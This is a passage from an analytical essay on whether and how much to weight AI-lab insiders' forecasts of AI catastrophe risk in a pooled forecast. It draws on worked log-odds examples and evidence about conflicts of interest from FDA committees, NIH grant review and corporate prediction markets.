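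In the ten-person pool, averaging in log-odds gives 10.6% for the outsiders and 2.9% for the insiders. The pooled forecast is 6.3% if the insiders get a weight of 0.41, and 9.6% if they get 0.08. Any weight above about 0.05 keeps it below the 10% trigger. For w* to be as low as 0.05, the insiders' typical bias would have to be about 3.9 in log-odds, a factor of 48 in the odds. A government that wants to exclude these insiders so that the trigger fires would therefore need a reason other than accuracy, such as believing that a missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm.

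A low weight also discounts what insiders know. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that a weighted average gives the right weight to information all forecasters have and too little to information only some of them have. At a weight of 0.08, evidence that only the insiders have seen moves the pooled forecast 8% as far as it should.

### Why more insiders do not help much

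Adding more insiders to a pool averages out the mistakes each makes separately, such as misreading a question. It also reduces biases that point in different directions, as when one employee plays down a danger and another exaggerates it. But it doesn't reduce a bias they all share. If every insider's forecast is 1 too low in log-odds, the average of a thousand such forecasts is also 1 too low.

Suppose that, in the worked example, 0.12 of the insiders' variance comes from mistakes they share, such as trusting the same flawed internal test, and 0.24 from individual mistakes. With thirty insiders instead of three, the individual part falls to 0.024. The best weight for the insiders rises only from 0.41 to 0.46 if the typical bias is 1, and stays at about 0.08 if it is 3. Their share by head count rises from 30% to 81%, because the pool now has thirty insiders and seven outsiders. With a bias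 of 3, weighting by head count would make the expected squared error six times as large as excluding the insiders would. Giving everyone equal weight therefore makes the effect of the insiders' bias depend on how many of them the panel recruits.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a group of sources with positively correlated errors is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. For example, twenty equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.9 independent forecasters, and adding more forecasters like them can never raise that number above two.

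Insiders and outsiders may also share some bias, since outsiders read what the labs publish. If both groups' forecasts are too low by the same amount, any weighted average of them is too low by that amount. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, when they combined forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones. They had trained their correction methods on provisional demand figures, which gave the methods a shared bias relative to the final figures. The combination improved on the official forecast in only four zones. After they retrained the methods on the final figures, it improved on the official forecast in all seven, so the gain came from better evidence rather than different weights.

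If outsiders have picked up some of the insiders' bias, the assumption that this bias is independent of the outsiders' errors fails, and excluding insiders completely can be best. If the outsiders in the worked example have absorbed half of the insiders' bias, the best weight for insiders is zero once their typical bias passes about 1.8, because including them adds more of an error that the pool already contains. Excluding them still leaves half the bias in the pooled forecast.

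Honest forecasters with no stake can also share an error because they rely on the same public information. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, notes that this error does not shrink as the crowd grows. To correct for it, Rilling also asks each person to predict the others' average answer. People with private information usually expect others to stay closer to what everyone knows. If *f* is the average forecast and *g* is the average prediction of other people's forecasts, *f* − *g* shows whether private information is pushing forecasts up or down. Rilling's corrected forecast is 3*f* − 2*g*, so if *f* is 9% and *g* is 8%, it is 11%. This method beat the simple mean in all twelve experiments Rilling used, which covered calorie counts, grocery prices, coin flips, basketball games and trivia.

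The method would be risky in a pool with biased insiders. An insider who sincerely but wrongly gives a low estimate, and knows that outsiders will give higher ones, looks the same as one with private evidence that the risk is low. The correction would then push the pooled forecast further toward the bias.

### Known and unknown bias

If a panel knows how biased the insiders are, it should correct their forecasts instead of discounting them. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) recommends removing any bias from forecasts before combining them. If insiders are always 1 too low in log-odds, the panel can add 1 to their average. This makes B zero and, in the worked example, raises the insiders' best weight from 0.41 to 0.83.

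A panel will usually have only a rough idea of the bias. Suppose it expects insiders to be 1 too low in log-odds, give or take 0.5. Without a correction, B is 1² + 0.5², or 1.25, and the best weight is 0.36. Adding 1 to the insiders' average removes the expected part of the bias, which lowers B to 0.25 and raises the best weight to 0.66. In the ten-person pool, the correction raises the insiders' average from 2.9% to 7.5%, and the pooled forecast becomes 8.4%.

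If insiders are as likely to be too high as too low, their expected bias is zero, so the panel has no bias to subtract and can only give them less weight. This is often true of AI risk, because a stake in a lab can push forecasts either way. Correcting in the wrong direction can produce more error than excluding insiders. If the insiders in the last example were actually 1 too high, adding another 1 and giving them a weight of 0.66 would make the expected squared error about twice that of exclusion.

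Small corrections can also do harm when they rest on little data. In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) took four economic models' forecasts of US gross national product and subtracted each model's average past error. The combined forecasts became slightly worse. None of the average errors was significantly different from zero, so the correction was probably mostly noise.

### Why equal weights often win

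The formula gives the best weight only if the panel knows the four quantities. When forecasters estimate weights from past errors, the combined forecast is often less accurate than a simple average, a finding researchers call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than fifty years of work and concluded that simple averages are hard to beat. In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data.

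Clemen and Winkler's study of economic models shows how estimated weights go wrong. The four models' errors had correlations between 0.82 and 0.96, so small changes in the estimates caused large changes in the weights. In one case, the models predicted growth of between 3.3% and 8.5%. The supposedly optimal weights, estimated from only five past quarters, ranged from −2.4 to 3.4 and gave a combined forecast of −9.0%, when actual growth was 6.8%. Even with twenty past quarters, the simple average's squared error was 17.6% lower on average than that of the estimated weights.

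Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues explain this mathematically in *The forecast combination puzzle*. An estimated weight varies by chance, which adds variance to the combined forecast. In the simplest case, the extra error is the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. With biased insiders, the second factor becomes the expected squared gap between the two groups' forecasts.

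In the worked example with a bias of 1, giving each group half the weight produces an expected squared error of 0.69, compared with 0.67 at the best weight of 0.41. If a panel instead estimates the weight, and its estimate is right on average but typically off by 0.2, the expected squared error is 0.75. Estimating the weight beats the equal split only if the estimate is typically off by less than about 0.09.

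*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a different explanation. When two combinations use the same underlying forecasts, random variation in those forecasts can hide even large differences caused by the weights, so better weights may exist that tests can't detect. Under either explanation, a panel would struggle to learn the right weight for insiders from a few dozen resolved questions.

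The puzzle is a weaker argument for equal weights when one group may be badly biased. Clemen and Winkler recommend equal weights for forecasters in the same "league", and their models had almost no bias. In the worked example with a bias of 3, the expected squared error is 2.69 with an equal split between the groups, 1.33 with an estimated weight that is typically off by 0.2, and 1 with exclusion. In general, an estimated weight that is right on average beats exclusion only if its typical error is smaller than w*.

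As a compromise, Clemen and Winkler suggest treating forecasters as interchangeable only with others of the same type. A panel on AI risk could weight all insiders alike and all outsiders alike, so that it has to choose only one number, the relative weight of the two groups, instead of ten.

### When nobody knows the bias

The values of B and c in the worked example are invented. Nobody knows the real values for AI risk, because no AI catastrophe has happened and so nobody can check insiders' forecasts of one. Still, some conclusions hold for a wide range of values. The next table gives the largest bias, as a factor in the odds, at which including insiders is still better than excluding them. The outsiders' variance is 1 throughout.

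| Assumption about insiders | Sᵢ | c | Break-even bias at 30% weight | Break-even bias at 15% weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors unrelated to outsiders' | 0.36 | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Worked example | 0.36 | 0.2 | 8 | 23 |
| Errors closely related to outsiders' | 0.36 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 12 |
| Closely related and no more precise | 1 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Nearly the same information as outsiders | 1 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.5 |

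A weight of 15% is a fairly safe choice. In the first four rows, it beats exclusion unless insiders are typically off by a factor of more than ten. In the worked example, it cuts the expected squared error by 20% if the bias is 1 and by 2% if the bias is 3. In the ten-person pool, it counts each insider as about 0.4 of an outsider. A weight of 30% reduces the error more if the bias is small, but it is riskier, especially if insiders know little that outsiders don't. Exclusion does best in the last row, which may describe questions on which the labs have already published most of what they know.

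The size of the bias matters only relative to the outsiders' own error. Suppose the outsiders in the worked example are typically off by 2 instead of 1, with everything else unchanged. The insiders' best weight at a bias of 3 rises from 0.08 to 0.29, and including them at 30% is now much better than leaving them out. An error of that size is plausible for questions about extinction. The XPT's final medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, are 2.1 apart in log-odds, so at least one of them must be off by a factor of 2.8 or more in the odds. People who think nobody can forecast AI risk well therefore have less reason to exclude insiders for bias, unless they think insiders' errors grow just as much as outsiders' do.

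Another approach to missing information is to choose the method that does best in the worst case. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, call this the predominant approach in practice. Arieli and colleagues show that it can achieve little without further assumptions. Two forecasters may each say 50% even though their combined evidence would settle the question. If a panel must guard against such cases, no method can guarantee a better result than always answering 50%.

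In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) assume, roughly, that each extra forecaster's information adds less than the previous one's. Averaging then has a clearly better guarantee than picking one expert at random, and no method that uses only the forecasts can do substantially better. But these results also assume that every forecaster reasons correctly from honest evidence. If insiders' bias could be any size, giving them any positive weight makes the worst-case error unlimited, so excluding them is always better by that standard. A worst-case analysis therefore needs to assume some limit on the bias.

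The gap between the groups can help set that limit. In the ten-person pool, the two averages differ by 1.39 in log-odds. If insiders were 3 too low, and the worked example's other values were right, a gap that small would appear only about one time in twenty. The squared gap is 1.93, close to the 1.96 expected in the worked example for a bias of 1. One question is weak evidence, but a panel can average the squared gap over many similar questions without waiting for any to resolve. This average estimates the whole denominator of w*, so the panel doesn't need to know B separately. It still has to judge the numerator, which is how much of the outsiders' error the insiders could correct.

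## The case for excluding insiders

The formula for the best weight almost never gives zero, because insiders nearly always know something that outsiders don't. Someone who wants to exclude them therefore has to argue that a panel can't find the right weight, or that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. The argument has five premises:

1. Insiders gain or lose by the pooled forecast.
2. This stake shifts their answers.
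3. Nobody can measure the shift well enough to remove it.
4. The pool loses little accuracy without insiders.
5. A pool that guides policy must look impartial.

The first four premises form one argument about accuracy, which fails if any of them is false. For example, if a panel could measure the shift, it could subtract that shift and keep what insiders know. The premise about impartiality requires only that insiders have a visible stake, so it could justify exclusion even if every insider were honest and accurate.

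The evidence on accuracy has to come from other fields. Researchers have measured how experts with conflicts of interest behave in drug regulation, research funding and company forecasting.

### How much an insider stands to gain

Insiders together have a lot of money at stake, but each has little chance of changing the pooled forecast. Suppose an employee owns $10 million of lab shares, and a policy triggered by the forecast would cut their value by 10%, or $1 million. If the employee's answer has a 1 in 100 chance of deciding whether the policy takes effect, a misleading answer is worth $10,000 on average. In a much larger pool, the chance might be 1 in 10,000 and the answer worth $100. A misleading answer may be worth nothing if no decision depends on the forecast.

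An insider who did this calculation would often decide not to bother, but money also influences people who aren't calculating. *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (The Incidental Economist, 2014) describes doctors who attended two all-expenses-paid symposia on new drugs. Of those interviewed, 85% said that such invitations would not affect their use of the drugs, yet their prescriptions for them nearly tripled afterwards, far outpacing the national trend. The doctors had already had their trip, so the hope of future gain doesn't easily explain the change, although the talks may have persuaded some of them on the merits. Lab shares could similarly make insiders a little more receptive to reassuring arguments for years before anyone asks them for a forecast.

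### Votes on drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether drugs are safe and effective. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined the transcripts of 221 committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voter disclosed a conflict, meaning a financial tie to the drug's maker or to a competitor.

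Lurie and colleagues recounted the votes at 76 meetings that had a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug, leaving out members with conflicts of interest. The result became less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favorable at 8 and no different at 4. The committee's recommendation did not change at any meeting.

The count of 31 to 8 probably overstates the bias. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three members have conflicts, excluding them shrinks the margin from 12 to 9, so the recount looks less favorable to the drug even though the other nine members agreed with the three. Up to half of the recounted votes were unanimous in this way.

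A fairer test compares conflicted members with their colleagues at the same meeting and ignores unanimous votes. On the 23 votes that qualified, conflicted members were 1.10 times as likely as their colleagues to support the drug. If 60% of their colleagues voted yes, about 66% of conflicted members would. Lurie later called the relationship "small" in testimony for the consumer group CSPI (2024).

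Members with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely to support the drug, even though a competitor's shareholder should want the drug to fail. The ratio for ties to the drug's own maker was 0.74, but that figure comes from only 11 meetings and is too imprecise to support a conclusion. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may indicate a generally favorable attitude to the industry. If so, the votes reflect selection more than money, and the same may be true of lab employees' forecasts.

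A larger study found a clearer effect of money from the drug's maker. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, those tied only to the maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, and those who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone had 4.97 times the odds. The Incidental Economist expresses these results as probabilities of a favorable vote, which were 52% for committee members overall, 63% for those tied only to the maker and 84% for those on its advisory board.

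A vote isn't a probability forecast, so these figures are only a rough guide to bias in forecasts of AI risk. But if a stake shifted the odds in insiders' forecasts by a factor of five, their best weight in the earlier worked example would be 0.23, and including them at any weight below about 0.45 would be better than excluding them. Even the strongest effect in the drug data therefore favors down-weighting insiders over excluding them.

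Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds of voting for the drug, which Pham-Kanter could not distinguish from no effect. The estimate is too imprecise to be more than weak evidence that such ties are harmless. Still, it makes sense that someone paid by several rivals has less reason to favor one of them. On AI risk, having ties to several labs would help with a question such as which lab's model is safest, but not with one whose answer could slow down every lab, because someone with shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic would lose on all three.

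*FDA Advisory Committees* (Joseph Golec and James Cooper, Searle Civil Justice Institute, 2013) found even less bias in 5,719 votes from 1997 to 2012. Experts with conflicts of interest voted for approval 64.2% of the time, and other experts 62.6%. Excluding all the members with conflicts would have changed five results, three in the drug's favor and two against.

That study and Lurie's both found that removing conflicted members rarely changed a committee's recommendation. Readers might discount either study, since the institute's board included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, and the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* described Lurie's team as leading critics of the FDA. But the two teams' opposite leanings make their shared finding easier to believe.

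There was at least one important exception. In 2005, a committee voted on three COX-2 inhibitor painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market. Lurie and colleagues mention this meeting, but it took place after the period they studied. Bias can decide a close vote even if it doesn't change the outcome of most votes. The same concern applies to pooled forecasts of AI risk, which matter most when they are close to a threshold that triggers action.

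These studies also leave out drug company employees, the people who most resemble lab employees, because they may present evidence to the committees but not vote. The FDA also automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company. Only 19% of the consulting conflicts that Lurie and colleagues could value were worth over $10,000. The data are therefore direct evidence only about part-time consultants with small stakes, not about an engineer with millions of dollars in shares. The much stronger effect of sitting on a company's advisory board suggests that employees would be more biased still, but nobody has measured this because the FDA has never let employees vote.

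### Employees betting on their own company

Some companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees trade securities that pay out if an event happens. The price serves as a pooled forecast. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied these markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous producer of basic materials, and found that the markets beat the forecasts of the companies' own experts, with up to 25% lower mean squared error.

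Google employees bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as finishing a product on time. Prices were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on schedule, according to a draft by Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013). Employees had some control over that outcome and might want to impress their managers. On outside events, Google's traders were slightly too pessimistic, and the markets at the third company in the study, which covered only outside events, showed almost no bias. People's forecasts of their own work therefore seem to be the main concern.

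Google's share price also affected the forecasts. When the shares rose 2%, prediction market prices for outcomes that were good for the company were 3 to 4 percentage points higher. The effect disappeared within two days, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute it to mood rather than to news about the projects. If lab employees behave similarly, a panel that surveys them in the week their lab goes public may get different answers than it would a month later.

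The draft also reports that members of the project team and their friends made about 10% of the trades, leaned toward optimism and made no systematic profit. Software engineers who had worked at Google's headquarters for a long time were less optimistic and made more profit, and their trades pushed prices back toward accurate levels.

These results support the claim that a stake shifts people's answers, but they also count against excluding all insiders. The engineers who corrected the bias were Google employees too, so excluding all employees would have removed the correction along with the bias. A narrower rule, such as excluding only the project team, would have worked better. An AI panel could likewise exclude the people who built or tested a model from questions about that model, while keeping other staff.

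When the question is the risk of catastrophe, though, the whole company and its rivals have a stake in the answer. The engineers at Google could also profit from their colleagues' mistakes and see the result within a quarter, while people making forecasts for 2100 get no such feedback. The bias at Google had essentially disappeared by the end of the period studied, as experienced traders bet against it and unsuccessful ones dropped out.

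Employees don't always tell managers what they want to hear. After Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, employees trading in its internal prediction market gave the hire very poor odds. At a company meeting, another executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". But the traders had little to lose by being frank. The prizes were worth between $25 and $100 per active trader each quarter, and no regulator was watching the price.

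### Whether anyone can measure the shift

The best evidence that bias can be measured comes from grant review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds medical research, where committees of working scientists score applications. A reviewer who works in the same area as an applicant can judge the proposal better, but may also want that area to get the money.

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li found a way to separate the two effects, using data on almost 100,000 applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused favoritism with merit. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers at a meeting but by different numbers of permanent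 members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones, and Li's checks suggested that an application's quality was unrelated to which kind had cited the applicant.

Li also needed to know how good the applications were, including the rejected ones. Scientists often apply with research that is nearly finished and publish it even if they don't get the grant, so she matched applications to the papers that followed and counted those papers' citations.

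A biased committee funds more applications from its members' own areas at every level of quality, while a well-informed one funds more of the good applications and fewer of the bad ones. Li found both effects. A draft of the study (Li 2013) estimates that each additional permanent member close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%, and that about 0.5 points of this was due to bias. The link between quality and funding was also more than 50% stronger for applicants close to at least one permanent member, which suggests expertise.

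Li's study shows that researchers can measure how biased experts are. But she needed thousands of decisions, a source of variation unrelated to quality, and a measure of quality that became available years later. Nobody has a comparable measure of quality for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Short-run AI questions do resolve, but an insider's bias about next year's benchmark scores may be quite different from their bias about extinction.

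Without a good measure of the right answer, even the direction of a bias can be unclear. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak positive relation between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a statistically significant negative one under a broader definition. In research funding, the reviewers Li studied favored work close to their own, but *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose expertise was closer to a proposal judged it more harshly. They may have been biased against it, or they may have noticed more of its flaws.

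Golec and Cooper also used the stock market as a benchmark for drug committees, as Gaffney (2015) reports in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*. Committees with conflicted members made up most of the sample but produced only 42% of the approvals that surprised investors. This is weaker evidence of impartiality than it looks, because a biased vote won't surprise investors who already expect the committee to favor the company.

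A panel can't correct for insiders' bias by asking them how biased they are. The Incidental Economist describes a survey of radiation oncologists in which 5% thought gifts might affect them, but a third thought gifts would affect other radiation oncologists. In another survey, more than 60% of medical residents said gifts could not influence them, but only 16% believed that of other residents.

If the bias is large enough, an adviser's opinion can become useless even when the adviser knows the truth. Li's draft models this with a reviewer who learns something about a project's quality and then recommends it or not to a committee that can't check the reasons. The committee wants to fund the project if its quality is above some level *U*. The reviewer gets an extra benefit *B* if the project is funded, so the reviewer recommends every project whose quality seems to be above *U* − *B*.

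Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the reviewer knows it exactly, and *U* is 0.6. With no bias, the reviewer recommends projects above 0.6, and their average quality is 0.8. With a bias of 0.2, the reviewer recommends everything above 0.4, and the average falls to 0.7. The committee should still follow the advice, because 0.7 is above *U*. At a bias of 0.4, the average falls to 0.6, and with any larger bias the committee does better to ignore the reviewer.

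This argument supports exclusion more strongly than the formula for the best weight can, because the formula assumes that insiders report what they believe. But the argument applies only when the bias is large and the adviser offers nothing except a recommendation. In the example, the advice becomes worthless only once the reviewer is willing to recommend projects with as little as a third of the required quality.

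### What the pool loses

A panel that can't correct insiders' forecasts may still want to exclude insiders if it would lose little by doing so. Li's draft estimates that the research funded by NIH committees would have been only 2 to 3% worse, measured by publications and citations, if the committees had treated applicants close to their permanent members like any others. The published version concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Someone who cares a great deal about fairness could reasonably accept that loss. But the committees in this calculation still consist of active scientists who know the general field, so it is weak evidence about the effect of replacing experts with people from outside the field.

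Drug regulation provides a more direct test, because Congress limited the number of conflicted experts on FDA committees in 2007. According to the Searle Civil Justice Institute, the director of the FDA's drug center said the limits made it hard to find members with experience in highly technical drug science. Cooper and Golec found that the law, which in effect excluded conflicted members, sharply reduced the committees' average expertise. Votes for approval also increased, the opposite of what critics of industry influence wanted. The increase may have had other causes, such as a change in the quality of the drugs under review. But less expert members may also be worse at finding a drug's faults, which would be a serious problem on a panel about AI risk, where the main thing to avoid is overlooking a danger.

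Lurie and colleagues were more hopeful that the FDA could find enough unconflicted experts if it tried, because 7 of the 16 committees they studied had kept their conflict rates at or below 20%. Congress removed the limits in 2012, which Medical Xpress (2013) reports was a top priority for the drug industry.

How easily a panel can replace AI insiders depends heavily on the question. Thousands of doctors who don't work for a heart drug's maker can assess the drug, because they can read the trial data. Many outsiders can also forecast whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, which depends on politics, economics and war as well as on machine learning. The XPT's AI experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so a panel may not lose much by excluding specialists on similar questions. But that result doesn't show what private information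 from a lab would have added.

Private information can be decisive on narrow questions. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with using confidential search data to bet on which celebrities would top Google's annual search rankings. He allegedly made about $1.2 million on the prediction market Polymarket, according to *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (Sidley, 2026). If the charges are accurate, general forecasting skill could not have replaced his access to that data.

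But insiders may not be allowed to use such knowledge in a forecast. OpenAI fired an employee who had used its confidential information on prediction markets, and a spokesperson said company policy forbids using such information for personal gain (Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired). The same policy might cover forecasts for a panel that pays prizes for accuracy. An insider who followed it would have to forecast as if they had seen only public evidence, so the panel would lose less by excluding them.

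### Looking impartial

The strongest case for exclusion doesn't depend on how accurate insiders' forecasts are. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a lawsuit against it, even if everyone trusts the judge to be fair. Lurie and colleagues make a similar comparison with juries, noting that courts often dismiss jurors just for reading newspaper coverage of a trial. They argue that a 10% greater tendency to favor one side would never be acceptable in a juror.

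In practice, a forecast is useful to a government only if the government relies on it, and it may not rely on a forecast that its opponents can dismiss as the industry's own. In the earlier worked example, with a typical bias of 1, a pool of outsiders has an expected squared error of 1 in log-odds, and a pool that also gives insiders their best weight has an error of 0.67. If the government's unaided guess has an error of 2, the two pools reduce it by 1 and 1.33. Excluding insiders therefore gives the better result on average if including them would make the government less than three quarters as likely to use the forecast, even though excluding them makes the forecast less accurate.

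The history of the drug committees suggests that appearances do have this effect. After the painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004, critics attacked the FDA because four of the six members of the committee that had recommended approving it had needed conflict-of-interest waivers. Members of Congress proposed banning conflicted members completely in 2005, and Congress passed the limits in 2007. In between, Lurie and colleagues published their recount, which found that conflicts had not changed a single recommendation, but this did not settle the matter. The FDA's supporters took it as proof that the existing rules worked, according to the Los Angeles Times, while Lurie and colleagues called for members with large conflicts to stand aside.

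Expecting bias can also change how people behave. Li told Kellogg Insight that researchers who expect the NIH to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. Outsiders on an AI panel might likewise spend less time on their forecasts if they thought lab employees would outvote them.

Excluding people with visible financial ties may only make the remaining interests harder to see. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has acted against conflicts among its scientific committee members but paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives. Some of these representatives belong to organizations that take money from drug companies. In Golec and Cooper's data, patient representatives with conflicts voted for approval 85.7% of the time,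 compared with 68.2% for those without. This gap is much larger than the one among the experts, but the numbers are small and the difference is only borderline significant.

Outsiders on AI risk panels can also have indirect financial ties to labs, such as a researcher at a charity whose donors own lab shares. Other outsiders have built careers on warning about AI and would find it embarrassing to conclude that the danger is small. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* treats this kind of "intellectual bias" as a separate problem from financial conflicts. If a panel excludes lab employees but keeps their best-known critics, people who work in the industry will have good reason to doubt that it is impartial.

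Exclusion may also fail to convince its intended audience. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, but David Sacks still suggested that Coxon's resignation was orchestrated. A panel should therefore find out whether the people who need to trust its forecast object to insiders, and whether publishing each forecaster's conflicts of interest would satisfy them.

If people object to including insiders, and the forecast triggers a binding measure such as a licensing rule, looking impartial can be a sufficient reason for exclusion. It is a much weaker reason when researchers are running a survey to find out what people who know about AI believe.

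### Forecasting an unreleased model

Exclusion is hardest to defend when the question is about a model that only its developer has seen. Suppose a lab has trained a new model, and a government asks a forecasting panel whether the model will be able to break into a well-defended computer network without human help when official testers examine it in three months. The panel excludes everyone with a tie to any lab.

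If the panel excludes only people with a job or financial stake in a lab, it still has academics, superforecasters, former employees who have sold their shares, and any independent evaluators the lab has let test the model. If it uses the FDA's categories, which also cover consulting, contracts and research grants, it loses professors with lab funding and evaluators paid by labs. Most of the remaining members would know only released models. They could extrapolate from those, perhaps well, but they couldn't know whether the new model's training run had gone better or worse than usual.

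Suppose outsiders give a model a 20% chance of passing a test, and they are well calibrated, so one in five such models passes. Their expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. The lab's employees have already run the test and know the result. If they say 0% when the model has failed, they will do better than the outsiders as long as they say more than about 11% when it has passed. Excluding them would therefore make the forecast more accurate only if they hid almost everything they know.

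The answer changes if the panel asks the same people about a catastrophe by 2100. Suppose the chance is 9% if the model passes the test and 4% if it fails. Outsiders who don't know the result should forecast the weighted average, 5%. Knowing the result would improve their expected Brier score by only 0.0004. If insiders know the result but their stake makes their forecasts 2 percentage points too low, the bias would cancel that gain, and any larger bias would make them score worse than the outsiders.

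A panel could therefore exclude lab employees from long-run questions and still want them for questions about the new model. If it must also look impartial on questions about the model, it needs either forecasters who have access to the model and no stake in the answer, such as government testers, or a way for employees to share what they know without forecasting. If the lab refuses both, the panel has to choose between forecasters with a stake in the answer and forecasters who have never seen the model.

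## Discounts and robust averages when insiders adjust their answers

The formula for the best weight assumes that insiders report what they believe. Insiders who know that the panel will discount their answers can exaggerate to cancel the discount. A panel that doesn't trust insiders to be honest therefore needs either an averaging method that limits how far a false answer can move the pooled forecast, or an incentive for insiders to answer honestly.

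### Exaggerating against a discount

In the ten-person pool, the three insiders have 30% of the weight, and averaging log-odds with equal weights gives 7.3%. If the panel cuts the insiders' share to 15% and they answer as before, the pooled forecast rises to 8.8%. But they can bring it back to 7.3% by doubling their distance from the outsiders' average in log-odds, which means lowering their own average from 2.9% to 0.74%. In general, cutting the insiders' weight from *v* to *w* gives them a reason to multiply that distance by *v*/*w*.

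With a plain mean, the insiders cannot fully offset a discount by lowering their answers. Halving each insider's weight raises the mean from 8.9% to 9.9%, and if all three then answered 0%, it would fall only to 9.4%.

A panel that knows how much the insiders exaggerate can correct for it. If they have doubled the distance between their forecast and the outsiders', the panel can halve that distance and recover the 2.9%. This works only while the insiders keep exaggerating by the same factor. Once they expect the correction, they have a reason to quadruple the distance, and the panel then has a reason to quarter it. This escalation has no limit if insiders can submit any number.

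*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a well-informed sender reveals to a receiver whose interests differ from the sender's. The sender gives the receiver a message, and the receiver makes a decision that affects them both. Each knows what the other wants. The sender in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the message tends to carry more information when their interests are closer.

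A panel can believe a range from an insider even when it can't believe an exact number. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%, and an insider wants the panel's estimate to be 2 percentage points below the truth. The panel can't believe an exact number, because the insider would always subtract 2. But if the insider can only answer "below 14%" or "above 14%", the panel can believe the answer and estimate 7% or 17%. An insider who puts the risk at 15% wants the panel to estimate 13%. The true answer leads to an estimate 4 points too high and the false one to an estimate 6 points too low, so the insider prefers to tell the truth.

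If the insider wanted the estimate to be only half a point too low, the panel could learn which of four ranges the risk was in, but if the insider wanted it at least 5 points too low, no message would be believable. Someone who loses money whenever a trigger fires, whatever the true risk, is in the second situation, so the panel learns nothing from their unsupported number.

The model assumes that the panel knows the insider's motive. Cain points out in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that Sobel and Crawford did not analyze the case where the motive is unknown. That case is more realistic for AI risk, because a stake in a lab can push forecasts up or down. Suppose an insider says 3%, and the panel knows only that insiders shift their answers by 1 in log-odds, some up and some down. The insider may believe 7.8% or 1.1%. The panel doesn't know which way to correct the answer, so it can only give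 it less weight.

Cain found that advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and that their audiences discount too little. One reason is anchoring, in which a number people have in mind pulls their estimates toward it. Cain describes an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the sum as a year and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. People with higher sums tended to guess later years. An insider's forecast of 0.1% may likewise lower the estimate of a reader who has decided to ignore it.

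Telling readers about a conflict of interest may not help much. In 2019, Sah repeated the disclosure experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) and found that the warning had little or no effect on how much people discounted the advice. Consulting several biased advisers isn't a reliable solution either. In theory, a reader can sometimes recover the whole truth by comparing them, but in Vespa and Wilson's laboratory experiment, the advisers exaggerated, the readers used rules of thumb that were not always rational, and usually only part of the information got through.

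### How far three insiders can move each average

Suppose the three insiders agree on their answers in advance and don't care about accuracy. The table shows the lowest and highest pooled forecasts they can produce while the seven outsiders keep their answers of 5, 8, 10, 10, 12, 15 and 20%.

| Method | Insiders say 2, 3 and 4% | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 8.9% | 8.0% | 38.0% |
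| Mean, insiders at half weight | 9.9% | 9.4% | 27.1% |
| Median | 9% | 9% | 13.5% |
| Mean without the lowest and highest answers | 8.4% | 7.5% | 34.4% |
| Mean without the three lowest and three highest | 8.3% | 8.3% | 14.3% |
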